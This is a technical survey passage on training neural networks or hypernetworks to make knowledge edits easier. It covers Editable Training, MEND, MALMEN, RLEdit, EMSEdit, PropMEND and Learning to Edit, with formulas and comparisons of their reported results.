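If some models withstand editing better than others, comparing them might show how to build an editable one. Li and colleagues edited six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. ROME harmed general abilities more slowly in the larger models, but MEMIT did not. Li and colleagues also conclude that chat models degrade more slowly than base models. For MEMIT, this holds on Llama-2-7B but not on Mistral-7B, where 100 edits reduced the chat version's MMLU score to zero and the base version's to 24.6%.

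Results for the same editor on almost the same model can also conflict. In the table above, AlphaEdit keeps 97.3% of its ZsRE edits on Qwen2.5-7B after more than 19,000 edits. Jeong and colleagues ran AlphaEdit on the instruction-trained version of that model and measured 42.8% after 3,000 edits, while general ability fell from 54.8% to 28.8%. On CounterFact, the model kept none of their edits. Instruction training might explain part of the difference, but settings such as the choice of layers and batch size could matter just as much. We can't tell whether Qwen is easier or harder to edit than Llama until someone compares models with these settings held fixed.

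## Can a network be trained so that later edits succeed?

To test whether training can make a network easier to edit, researchers can train the same network twice, once normally and once in preparation for edits, and then apply the same editor to both. This is cleaner than comparing models such as Qwen and Llama, which differ in many other ways. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) reports this experiment on image classifiers and a small translation model. Its method, Editable Training, simulates the few steps of gradient descent that the editor will later take, and adjusts the starting weights until the simulated edits work well.

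One motivation for training networks to be editable is that a single error can do serious harm, as when a self-driving car fails to recognize a pedestrian. Besides retraining, a common fix is a lookup table that overrides the network on known errors, but it fails when the input changes slightly, for example when the same object appears from another angle.

### The gradient-descent editor

Suppose a classifier labels a photo "plane" and should label it "bird". Sinitsin and colleagues measure how far the network is from the requested label $y_{\text{ref}}$ with

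$$l_e(\theta) = \max_{y}\,\log p(y \mid x, \theta) - \log p(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x, \theta)$$

where $x$ is the photo and $\theta$ stands for all the weights. If the network gives "plane" 70% and "bird" 20%, $l_e$ is $\log(0.7/0.2)$, or about 1.25. It reaches zero as soon as "bird" is the most likely label.

The editor repeats the step

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\, l_e(\theta)$$

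until $l_e$ is zero or it has taken $k$ steps, with $k = 10$ in the first experiments. The step size is $\alpha$. The editor doesn't push the new label's probability any higher once that label is in the lead. Gupta and colleagues later found that a similar stopping rule helps AlphaEdit's edits last through long sequences.

### Training through the edit

During Editable Training, each batch includes a trial edit. The procedure takes a training image, picks a random label for it and runs the editor, which gives edited weights $\hat\theta = \mathrm{Edit}(\theta, l_e)$. It then computes

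$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}(\theta) + c_{\text{edit}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}(\theta) + c_{\text{loc}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}(\theta)$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}$ is the ordinary training loss. It depends on the unedited weights and keeps the network good at its main task.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} = \max(0,\, l_e(\hat\theta))$ is the distance that remains after the editor has finished. It is zero if the trial edit succeeded within $k$ steps.
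- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} = \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x, \theta)\,\|\,p(y \mid x, \hat\theta)\big)$ measures how much the trial edit changed the network's predictions on ordinary inputs.

The constants $c_{\text{edit}}$ and $c_{\text{loc}}$ set how much the last two terms count. Training then discards the trial edit and updates the original weights $\theta$ to reduce the total.

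To do so, it has to work out how a small change in $\theta$ would affect the outcome of the edit. Every step of the editor is differentiable, so ordinary backpropagation can run through it. For an edit of one step, $\hat\theta = \theta - \alpha\nabla l_e(\theta)$, and the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial \theta} = I - \alpha\,\nabla^2 l_e(\theta)$$

The second term describes how the direction of the edit changes with the starting weights, which lets training shape future edits. Computing it takes a lot of memory, because the computer has to store the intermediate results of every editing step. The technique comes from meta-learning, where researchers search for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few steps. Editable Training also learns the step size $\alpha$.

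The objective has no term for generalization, so a network could satisfy all three terms and still apply the new label only to the photo it was edited on.

### An illustration with one linear layer

The following simplified case, which is an illustration and not part of the paper, shows why the starting weights can matter. Suppose the editor changes only a final linear layer, which turns a feature vector $h$ into label scores $z = Wh$. Let $h_e$ be the features of the edited photo and $\delta$ the gradient of the edit loss with respect to its scores. The gradient for the weights is then $\delta h_e^T$, a formula that Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, derive for feed-forward layers and use in their trained editor, MEND. One step changes the scores of any other input by

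$$\Delta z = -\alpha\,\delta\,(h_e^T h)$$

If all feature vectors have length one, the edit changes the edited photo's scores by $-\alpha\delta$. It changes every other input's scores by the same amount multiplied by $h_e^T h$, the overlap between that input's feature vector and the edited photo's.

Suppose an edit raises "bird" by 2 points relative to "plane" on the edited photo. A photo of a plane has an overlap of 0.6 with the edited photo, so "bird" gains 1.2 points there too. If "plane" was ahead by 1 point, the network now misclassifies the plane as a bird. If training had reduced the overlap to 0.1, "bird" would have gained only 0.2 points and the label would have stayed correct. The edit would have worked equally well on the edited photo in both cases.

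A similar formula describes ROME's side effects, but ROME edits a finished model and can't change the overlaps between features, as Editable Training can. Editable Training can't remove all the overlaps, because the network needs shared features to recognize two different planes as planes. An edit also needs some overlap to carry over to other photos of the same bird.

Sinitsin and colleagues found that edits to an ordinary network did the most damage to its classification of images from the edited image's original class. After Editable Training, the effects of an edit depended less on that class, and the researchers suggest that the network had learned features that protect the rest of the class. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports a related pattern in large language models trained on questions they had answered incorrectly. Forgetting was concentrated among the known answers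 whose gradients conflicted most strongly with those of the new answers.

### Results on small images

The first experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, and the classifier ResNet-18. Sinitsin and colleagues made 1,000 separate edits, each changing the network to give one test image a random and usually wrong label. They measured drawdown, the average change in the network's error on all 10,000 test images after an edit. The figures are in percent.

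| Training | Editor | Test error before edits | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Gradient descent, all layers | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary | RMSProp, one group of layers | 6.3 | 1.77 |
| Ordinary | RMSProp with a penalty on changing important weights | 6.3 | 1.24 |
| Editable | Gradient descent, all layers | 6.34 | 1.42 |
| Editable | RMSProp, one group of layers | 6.31 | 0.86 |
| Editable, larger $c_{\text{loc}}$ | RMSProp, one group of layers | 7.19 | 0.65 |

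When edits were made with RMSProp, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight, Editable Training reduced drawdown from 1.77% to 0.86%. An edit changed the number of errors by 86 images on average, compared with 177 for the ordinary network. Editable Training left the test error almost unchanged, but it took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, even though the trial edits changed only one of the network's four main groups of layers.

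A larger $c_{\text{loc}}$ reduced drawdown further, to 0.65%, but raised the test error to 7.19%. The network made 88 more errors before any edit, but each edit added about 21 fewer. If the errors from successive edits simply added up, the larger $c_{\text{loc}}$ would result in fewer total errors only from the fifth edit onwards.

Improving the editor gave more than half of the improvement from Editable Training, without any special training of the network. On the ordinary network, switching from plain gradient descent to RMSProp on a well-chosen group of layers cut drawdown from 3.8% to 1.77%. When RMSProp edited the first group of layers instead, drawdown was 22.8%. Adding a penalty on changes to important weights (elastic weight consolidation) reduced drawdown to 1.24%, though 1.9% of edits then failed. The paper doesn't report results for the penalty on an editable network, so we don't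 know whether the two gains would add up.

The editable networks in the table have slightly different test errors, which suggests that Sinitsin and colleagues trained a separate network for each editor. If so, the results don't show that a network trained for one editor is also easier to change with another. But the approach works with more than gradient descent. When the group trained a network to be edited by adding a vector to its hidden activations, drawdown was 1.06%.

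Drawdown can also understate how much an edit changes, because gains and losses cancel out. An edit that corrects the predictions for 50 images and makes 50 others wrong has a drawdown of zero. The training term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}$ counts every changed prediction.

### ImageNet and the distillation control

Few people would retrain a large network from scratch to make it easier to edit, so Sinitsin and colleagues also tried fine-tuning networks that were already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photos. For $\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}$ they used the difference between the new network's predictions and the original's, which trains the new network to copy the original's outputs (a method called distillation). They edited either an existing group of layers or a new layer added near the end.

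Fine-tuning might make a network easier to edit even without trial edits. A control network trained with the distillation term alone tests this. The table gives drawdown in percent for ResNet-18 and a deeper network, DenseNet-169.

| Training after pretraining | Layers edited | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Existing | 3.89 | 5.20 |
| Editable | Existing | 3.78 | 4.47 |
| None | Added | 9.18 | 9.05 |
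| Distillation alone | Added | 2.80 | 1.67 |
| Editable | Added | 0.57 | 0.96 |

On ResNet-18 with the added layer, drawdown fell from 9.18% to 0.57%. But the 9.18% is a weak baseline because the added layer still had random weights. Distillation alone accounts for about three quarters of the fall on ResNet-18 and nine tenths on DenseNet-169. The trial edits account for the rest, reducing drawdown from 2.80% to 0.57% on ResNet-18 and from 1.67% to 0.96% on DenseNet-169. These gains are still worthwhile, and test error was slightly lower than before fine-tuning. Later training methods need the same control, a model trained for just as long but without trial edits.

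The existing layers became only slightly easier to edit. Their learning rate was a hundred times smaller than the added layer's, so they may not have changed enough. The experiment therefore can't show whether an already trained network needs an extra layer to become editable. On CIFAR-10, where training started from scratch, existing layers did become easier to edit.

Random labels are also unlike real corrections, since someone is more likely to correct "plane" to "bird" than to "truck". Sinitsin and colleagues therefore took 1,000 photos from a collection that image classifiers nearly always get wrong and edited the network to give the right answers. Drawdown was 4.54% for the original ResNet-18, 1.62% after distillation and 0.31% after Editable Training with random labels. It fell to 0.15% when the trial edits used labels that the network rated about as likely as real corrections. Training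 on 6,500 other photos from the same collection did no better, at 0.17%.

This last comparison matters because nobody knows in advance which errors a model will have. Editable Training seems to require knowing only the general type of edit, not the particular facts.

To test generalization, the researchers edited the network's label for a photo, then showed it the most similar image they could find. The network gave the edited label 86.7% of the time. Similar images don't always show the same thing, so some of those answers could be side effects of the edit. The paper also gives no figure for an ordinary network.

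### Results on translation

The paper's only language task was German-to-English translation with a small transformer. An edit succeeded if it made the requested translation more likely than the alternatives found by a search. Sinitsin and colleagues measured damage in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely translations match human ones.

| Training | Step size | BLEU before edits | BLEU drawdown | Steps per edit |
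|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.001 | 34.77 | 0.76 | 2.35 |
| Editable | 0.001 | 34.80 | 0.35 | 3.07 |
| Editable | 0.0003 | 34.81 | 0.17 | 5.5 |

Drawdown fell from 0.76 to 0.17 with no loss of quality. But the 0.17 result combines Editable Training with a smaller step size, and the paper doesn't report how the ordinary model would do with smaller steps. With the step size unchanged, drawdown fell to 0.35, slightly less than half of the original. The edits were also fairly easy, because the requested translations were sampled from a model trained on the same data. Changing a fact would usually mean requesting an answer to which the model assigns a low probability.

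### Later tests on language models

Mitchell and colleagues tested Editable Training on three small language models when they introduced MEND. They used a single gradient step per edit to save computation, and measured edit success on both the edited input and rewordings of it.

| Model | Weights | Task | Success with fine-tuning | Success with Editable Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | Fact-checking | 76% | 99% |
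| BART-base | 139 million | Question answering | 96% | 99% |
| distilGPT-2 | 82 million | Continuing a text | 29% | 93% |

On the last task, fine-tuning also did about ten times as much damage to the model's general predictions. A student project at Stanford, *Selectively Editable Language Models*, applied a similar method to the same 82-million-weight model and also found that it improved editing and did less damage than fine-tuning.

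These were single edits. When Mitchell and colleagues made several edits to BART-base at once, success fell to 94% for five edits, 35% for 25 and 11% for 125, even though they had trained a separate model for each number of edits.

In their later paper on SERAC, Mitchell and colleagues tried the method on T5-large, a question-answering model with 770 million weights. With ten edits at once, 78.6% succeeded, compared with 57.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. But the edits also changed the answers to 35.4% of unrelated questions, while fine-tuning changed 5.4%. These percentages include every changed answer, so they aren't comparable with the drawdown on images. On harder test questions, including ones whose answers follow logically from the edit, the method's success rate fell to 50.9%, and the answers to 45.3% of unrelated questions changed.

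The largest published test of Editable Training seems to be the one on T5-large. No published test appears to use a language model with billions of weights, so the method's best results come from networks far smaller and less capable than current models. One reason is memory use, which prevented Mitchell and colleagues from running the method on models of 2.7 billion weights or more. Their results on batches of edits also give some reason to doubt that it would scale well to many edits, though they used only one editing step, whereas Sinitsin and colleagues allowed up to ten.

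### Training a gradient step to work like a prompt

Two newer methods use the same principle on somewhat larger models, but for different tasks. In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) note that a model usually makes better use of a statement in its prompt than of one it has just been trained on. For example, a model that reads "Bob works at Best Buy" in its prompt can answer whether Bob works at an electronics store. They trained Llama 3.2 1B so that one gradient step on such a statement would have the same effect as putting it in the prompt.

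For a statement $c$ and a question $q$, their objective is roughly

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(P_{\theta_B}(\cdot \mid c, q)\;\Big\|\;P_{\theta - \eta\nabla L(c,\theta)}(\cdot \mid q)\Big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta_B$ is the original model, with the statement in its prompt. The second distribution comes from the model being trained, after one step of size $\eta$ on the statement and without the statement in its prompt. Unlike Editable Training, this objective rewards the model for answering questions that follow from the new information, so it addresses ripple effects directly. However, the last term protects general language ability only *before* the step, and the objective has no term like $\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}$ to limit how the step changes unrelated answers.

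On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the model answered 47.3% correctly after an ordinary gradient step on the passage. This kind of training raised the figure to 58.6%, still far below the 87.7% the model reached with the passage in its prompt. These figures are for a version trained on the correct answers; training on the original model's predictions gave very similar results. Zhang and colleagues had first taught every model the format of the task, so the gain doesn't come just from practice with the questions.

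Training and updating only small add-on matrices (LoRA) worked better, raising accuracy from 45.1% to 72.0%. The researchers suggest that this restriction prevented overfitting, because the full model seemed to have too little training data. This fits the ImageNet results, where a small added component also became much easier to edit than the original network. On sentences about invented people, the trained model did very well on reworded statements but improved less on statements that reversed the order of name and description.

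In *Retrievable Gradients*, Su, Kang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to temporary edits. They leave Llama models of 1 and 3 billion weights unchanged and train add-on matrices so that one gradient step on a document helps answer questions about it. They then compute and store the gradient for every document in a collection. When a question arrives, the system finds the relevant documents, applies their gradients, answers and undoes the change, so damage can't build up from one question to the next.

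On the 1-billion-weight model, the average score over nine sets of questions rose from 31.4 to 59.2. As on ImageNet, a control achieved most of the improvement. A version fine-tuned for the task without access to the documents scored 51.4, so the stored gradients account for about 8 of the 28 points. Placing the documents in the prompt as well raised the score to 63.4.

### Does dropout make a model harder to edit?

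Rehearsing edits takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful if ordinary training choices also affected editability. One such choice is dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's internal values at each training step so that it can't rely too heavily on any one. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained versions of BERT with and without dropout on 10 billion tokens of web text.

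The researchers then shuffled facts within each relation, giving one subject another's object, and used two editors to teach the models the new pairings. MEND, which changes weights, succeeded more often on the model without dropout after enough pretraining. The difference was small but consistent over five runs. ReFT, which adjusts hidden states rather than weights, worked about equally well on both models. This is further evidence that editability depends on the editor.

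Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, so a weight edit has to change them all. They didn't look for such copies directly. The model without dropout was also better at predicting text and answering questions. It may instead have learned the facts and their various wordings better, which could make edits generalize more easily.

Leaving out dropout made the model both more capable and slightly more editable. The practical benefit is limited because, as the paper notes, recent open models such as LLaMA are not reported to use dropout.

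### Unstable facts and longer pretraining

Editability also varies from fact to fact within one model. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 1 billion weights on a version of Wikipedia labeled with the people, places and things each passage mentions. This let them count how often any two of these, such as France and Paris, had appeared together by any point in training.

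The edits were made in the prompt, not in the weights. The model was given "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", and the edit succeeded if the model continued with "Rome". Success was highest when the subject and its original answer had rarely appeared together in training. It was also higher when the subject and the new answer had rarely appeared together, perhaps because a new link between France and Rome is harder to add when the model already links them in other ways.

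Gottesman and colleagues also counted how often the model's answer to a question switched between right and wrong over six checkpoints saved during training. They excluded answers that never switched. Among the rest, edits to the final model were more likely to succeed on answers that had switched more often.

This is probably because the model has learned unstable answers only weakly, which also fits Yoon and colleagues' results on negation, where confident answers were the hardest to suppress. If so, instability helps predict which edits will work but isn't a good training goal, because the model would become easier to correct by learning facts less well. Well-learned facts might also respond differently to weight edits, which can force a new answer. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) adapts the editor to differences between facts, loosening its limits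 on the update for hard edits and tightening them for easy ones.

Length of training had a similar effect. At the first checkpoint tested, between 58% and 78% of the edits succeeded, depending on how common the facts were. After about one pass through Wikipedia, facts with strong associations had become hard to override. For facts with weaker associations, the success rate fell, partly recovered in the middle of training, and fell again towards the end. Gottesman and colleagues connect this with a finding by Springer and colleagues (2025) that models learn new material better when further training starts from an intermediate checkpoint.

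These models were trained on the same 3.6 billion tokens up to six times, whereas large models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so the repetition may have made their facts unusually hard to override. High success at the start of training is also easy to explain, since a model that hasn't yet learned the capital of France has little knowledge that would keep it from copying "Rome" from the previous sentence. Stopping pretraining early would therefore be a poor way to make a model editable. When Gottesman and colleagues tracked learning over the first 100,000 training steps, the model learned the largest share of new facts in the last 20,000.

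## Is it better to train the editor, or to train the model to follow edits?

After 2020, most researchers who trained anything for editing trained an editor rather than the model itself. Mitchell and colleagues, who introduced the trained editor MEND in 2021, distinguished *intrinsic* editability, which training builds into the model's own weights, from *extrinsic* editability, which a separate network supplies. Some later work went back to training the model, this time to apply corrections given in its prompt.

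### Why research moved to the editor

Mitchell and colleagues objected that Editable Training changes the model's predictions before anyone has asked for an edit, and that limiting this change requires keeping a copy of the original model in memory during training. They also objected that it has to compute gradients for the whole network, even if later edits will change only the last layer, and that every new model needs its own Editable Training. One trained editor could in theory serve several models, though they didn't try this.

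The objections about changed predictions and the second copy matter most to someone adapting a finished model. A developer who included trial edits from the start of training, as Sinitsin and colleagues did on CIFAR-10, would have no earlier model to match, but would still need extra compute to backpropagate through every trial edit.

### How MEND turns a gradient into an edit

MEND uses a small hypernetwork to turn the gradient from fine-tuning on a new fact into a better weight change. This is difficult because the gradient is so large. A weight matrix with $d = 10{,}000$ rows and columns has a gradient with 100 million entries, and even a single linear map from that gradient to a rank-one weight change would need about $2d^3$ weights, or two trillion.

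The gradient is simpler than its size suggests. For one token it is $\delta u^T$, where $u$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. This is the same kind of product as in the linear-layer illustration of Editable Training.

The two vectors $\delta$ and $u$ have 20,000 entries between them and determine the whole matrix. MEND's hypernetwork takes these vectors and returns two new ones, $\tilde\delta$ and $\tilde u$. The edit adds up the results over the tokens $t$, with a learned step size $\alpha$:

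$$\tilde W = W - \alpha \sum_t \tilde\delta_t\,\tilde u_t^T$$

MEND's hypernetwork initially returns its inputs unchanged, so its edits start as ordinary gradient steps and improve with training. Without this starting point, edit success on the 82-million-parameter distilGPT-2 fell from 86% to 27%.

The training loss is

$$0.1 \cdot \big(-\log p_{\tilde W}(y' \mid x')\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_W(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\,\|\,p_{\tilde W}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\big)$$

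where $x'$ is a rewording of the edited prompt, $y'$ its new answer, and $x_{\text{loc}}$ a randomly chosen unrelated input. Editable Training's loss has similar parts, but MEND adjusts only the hypernetwork, so it needs no term to keep the model good at its main task. MEND also trains directly for generalization, which the original Editable Training did not.

For single edits to small models, MEND was no better than Editable Training. The two were about level on BERT-base and BART-base, but on distilGPT-2 MEND's success was seven points lower, and it did more than twice as much damage to the model's general predictions. MEND was much better at making several edits at once, where Editable Training had mostly failed. It succeeded on 89% of edits to BART-base when making 25 together and on 67% when making 125. (The paper's text gives 96% for 25 edits, but its table says 89%.)

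MEND also ran on models of up to 11 billion weights, for which Editable Training needed too much memory. This was probably the main reason researchers moved from training the model to training the editor. Edit quality was a weaker reason, since on the 11-billion-weight model MEND succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 87% for plain fine-tuning.

Some of MEND's errors come from its training examples. After an edit that made Opel the maker of the Astra, one model also named Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf. Mitchell and colleagues attribute this to training with randomly chosen unrelated inputs, which are too easy. If those inputs never include questions about other car makers, the editor isn't trained to leave those answers unchanged.

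### Many edits at once

MEND handles a batch of edits by computing a weight change for each edit and adding up the changes. Suppose two edits have keys $u_1$ and $u_2$ and weight changes $S_1$ and $S_2$. The sum changes the layer's output for $u_1$ by $S_1u_1 + S_2u_1$, but only $S_1u_1$ was intended. With thousands of edits, the unintended terms can outweigh the intended ones.

MALMEN, which Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, introduced, keeps only the intended changes $d_j = S_ju_j$ and looks for one weight change that produces them all. With the keys as the columns of $U$ and the intended changes as the columns of $D$, it minimizes $\|SU - D\|^2 + \lambda\|S\|^2$, which gives

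$$S = DU^T(UU^T + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

This is almost MEMIT's formula, with two main differences. A hypernetwork supplies the desired changes, whereas MEMIT runs a gradient search for each fact, and $\lambda I$ replaces the summary of ordinary keys. The hypernetwork's training therefore has to provide most of the protection for other facts.

MALMEN made 8,192 ZsRE edits to GPT-J at once, with 99.7% success and 92.8% on rewordings. Its new way of combining edits explains much of the improvement over MEND. When Tan and colleagues went back to adding up the changes, success for 512 edits to GPT-2 fell from 99.7% to 52.2%. For 16,384 edits to GPT-J, MALMEN needed 12.25 hours, including training, while MEMIT needed 33.75. But an edit to "What is the capital of France?" didn't carry over to "Of what country is Paris the capital?"

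### Why a trained editor goes out of date

A hypernetwork learns which weight change suits a given gradient in the original model. Each edit alters the model, so the next fact produces a different gradient, and the same weight change has a different effect. Making the edits in one batch avoids this problem, but MALMEN doesn't solve it for edits made one after another. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* that hypernetwork editors tend to fail after about 100 edits in a row.

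Their editor, RLEdit, trains on whole sequences. At each step the hypernetwork edits the current model, including all the changes made so far, and receives a score

$$r_t = -\Big(L_t + \sum_{i=t-k}^{t-1}\mu^{\,t-i}L_i + \eta\,\|\Delta_t\|^2\Big)$$

Much like MEND's loss, $L_t$ measures whether the new edit succeeds and whether unrelated answers stay the same. The sum measures the last $k$ edits again, counting older ones less, and the last term penalizes large weight changes. RLEdit updates the hypernetwork only after adding up the scores for the full sequence. The score is differentiable and training backpropagates through it, so the method is close to MEND's training extended over many edits, although the paper calls it reinforcement learning. HiEdit, from Wang and colleagues, builds on the same idea.

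After 8,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 20, RLEdit's success rate was 89.4%, compared with 9.9% for MALMEN and zero for MEND. Li and colleagues also tried retraining the older hypernetworks before each edit, but MALMEN reached only 12.2% and MEND stayed at zero, so an outdated editor was not the whole problem. RLEdit's other two terms, which protect earlier edits and keep changes small, probably matter as much as training on an up-to-date model.

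AlphaEdit, which needs no trained editor, was close behind RLEdit at 86.8%, but including preparation it took about 6.2 seconds per edit, compared with 0.22 for RLEdit. Stricter scoring would probably lower these success rates. In the ZsRE test by Gu and colleagues, it lowered RLEdit's success rate far more than AlphaEdit's.

### Two steps per edit

*EMSEdit* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) addresses two other weaknesses. RLEdit and MALMEN need many training examples, and computing the KL term takes up to 43% of their training time because it requires running both the original and the edited model. EMSEdit takes two editing steps per batch, so it learns more from each example, and it replaces the KL term with a penalty on the size of the weight change. For sequences of edits, each of the two steps has its own hypernetwork.

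They compared it with RLEdit and with the training-free editor from *UltraEdit* (2025). The table gives percentages for Llama-3-8B after 18,000 ZsRE edits or 8,000 CounterFact edits, made in small batches.

| Editor | ZsRE, edit success | ZsRE, specificity | CounterFact, edit success | CounterFact, generalization | CounterFact, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLEdit | 90.2 | 42.0 | 64.0 | 57.6 | 41.7 |
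| UltraEdit | 87.4 | 49.9 | 63.6 | 48.4 | 43.9 |
| EMSEdit | 95.4 | 42.2 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 40.6 |

EMSEdit clearly has the highest success, and its training took 0.19 seconds per ZsRE edit, compared with 0.67 for RLEdit. But RLEdit is only slightly more successful than UltraEdit and has lower specificity, so training the editor seems to have helped little in that comparison. EMSEdit's second editing step may explain more of its lead than training does. When Li and colleagues added a second step to UltraEdit, its average score also rose by about 8%. Adding more steps can reduce success, though. With four steps, EMSEdit's success in a shorter sequence fell from 95.6% to 55.2%.

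### Training the editor on consequences

MEND's loss asks only for the new answer to a rewording. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, replaced the rewordings with questions about what follows from the edit. If the new fact is that Keir Starmer has become prime minister of the UK, one training question asks in what year the prime minister was born. For $P$ such questions $q_i$ with answers $a_i$, the editing term becomes

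$$L_e = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\log p_{\tilde W}(a_i \mid q_i)$$

The researchers first tested this on RippleEdits with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters. Many of the benchmark's answers appear word for word in the edit, so a model can get them right by copying, and the researchers scored those questions separately. Ordinary training on the new fact raised accuracy on those questions from 11.6% to 76.0% but lowered it on the rest from 9.2% to 7.8%. PropMEND scored 22.4% on the rest, the same as putting the fact in the prompt, while MEMIT, the next best editor, scored 12.7%.

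Small models often lack the other facts that these questions need. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote a second test about invented people and companies linked to well-known entities, such as the US. In one example, the edit is that Adam Jacobson was born in the US, and the question is what currency is used in the country where he was born. They varied whether the well-known entities and the relations (such as currency) had appeared in the editor's training. These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was first given some training on question answering.

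| Method | Both familiar | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| MEMIT | 16.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| PropMEND, larger editor and more training data | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |
| Fact in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |

In a smaller version of PropMEND, switching from consequence questions back to rewordings lowered accuracy on familiar material from 56.7% to 10.6%. The larger editor had 3.4 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model it edited, but it gained almost nothing when both the entities and the relations were new.

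One possible reason is that the editor partly memorizes the consequences. The hypernetwork could learn that an edit mentioning the US should also make "dollar" and "Washington" more likely, without the model looking up anything about the US. This would explain why the larger editor beats the prompt by 35 points on familiar material. On RippleEdits, PropMEND also raised accuracy from 27.7% to 35.4% on questions whose answers should *not* change, though the edit doesn't contain those answers. The editor may have learned about the dataset's facts or the form of its answers.

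PropMEND has so far made only one edit at a time. Combining its questions with RLEdit's sequences would be an obvious next experiment.

### Training the model to apply a stated edit

In the table above, putting the fact in the prompt is the only method that still works well on unfamiliar material, and it involves no training for edits. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Edit*, trained models to better use facts given in the prompt. Their prompt has separate marked places for the updated information and the question.

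The method has two phases. In the alignment phase, they fine-tune the model on 60,000 examples to teach three abilities:

- *Applying the edit where it matters.* If an edit changes the city where association football originated, the answer for "soccer" should change too, and so should the answer for the sport that AC Milan plays.
- *Ignoring it elsewhere.* The same edit should not change football's governing body.
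- *Writing normally.* Free-text answers and general instructions keep the model from replying to everything in a few words.

The training data pair questions that have the update in the prompt with questions that don't, so the model learns to give the new answer only when the update is there. After training, the model's weights no longer change. Edits go into a list, and a search model picks the three edits most similar to each question and adds them to the prompt.

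The largest gain was in using edits for reasoning, which the paper calls portability. With a single edit already in the prompt, LLaMA2-Chat-7B scored 86.7% after training, compared with 65.4% for SERAC, the best of the older editors, and 56.0% for MEND. Qwen-Chat-7B scored 86.5% against SERAC's 68.0%. LLaMA2 scored only 54.2% with the same prompt and no training, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the gain. Specificity was 80.6%, somewhat below MEND's 87.3%.

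PropMEND's results are a reason for caution here. Jiang and colleagues trained on examples from the training portions of several datasets and tested on the test portions of most of them. They didn't report results for relations missing from the training data, where the gain might be smaller. Newer models may also need less of this training, since they are already better at following prompts.

Average performance on six general benchmarks hardly changed, but individual scores did.

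| Benchmark | LLaMA2, before | LLaMA2, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonSenseQA | 69.9 | 67.2 | 77.6 | 74.7 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 65.0 | 61.3 | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| MMLU | 40.4 | 46.4 | 56.6 | 59.3 |
| Average of all six | 49.2 | 49.5 | 59.0 | 59.1 |

Training on edits may have weakened the model even though its average scores stayed stable. Without the free-text training data, LLaMA2's average fell to 43.9, so that data seems to have made up for the loss. A control model fine-tuned only on the general data would show how large the loss is, but the paper doesn't include one.

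### An edit the weights don't contain

Learning to Edit is closer to Editable Training than to MEND. Learning to Edit and Editable Training both change the model by training it with practice edits, before anyone knows which facts will need correcting. Editable Training makes each practice edit with a few gradient steps, while Learning to Edit states it in a sentence in the prompt.

A model trained to follow edits follows a stated update while its weights still hold the old fact, so the correction lasts only as long as the update reaches the prompt. Wang, Zhu and colleagues wouldn't count this as editing. The difference may not matter much to someone who only needs correct answers, until the search for the relevant edit fails. As the list of edits grew from 10 to 1,000, edit success stayed above 99%, but portability fell from 86.2% to 76.6%.

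The search is a likely cause, because questions about consequences often don't mention the edited subject. In one example, an edit gives Harrison Ford a false award, and the question asks which award the spouse of Melissa Mathison won. The trained model answers correctly when the edit is in its prompt, but the search first has to connect the question to Ford.

A model can also follow an update without holding the fact firmly. Sutradhar and Roger found that their similarly trained model backed down when challenged.

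On the other hand, a list of sentences is easy to read, correct and undo. Adding a thousand edits to the list doesn't change the weights, so it can't cause the collapse that follows long sequences of weight edits.

### Which option costs what

| Approach | What training changes | Where an edit ends up | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editable Training | The model | The model's weights | High memory use in training; predictions may change before any edit |
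| MEND and MALMEN | A hypernetwork for one model | The model's weights | New training for each model; failure in long sequences |
| RLEdit and EMSEdit | A hypernetwork, using sequences of edits | The model's weights | New training for each model; low specificity after thousands of edits |
| PropMEND | A hypernetwork, using consequences | The model's weights | A large editor; weak results on unfamiliar material |
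| Learning to Edit | The model, once | A list outside the model | About nine hours of fine-tuning; a search for every question; the old fact remains |

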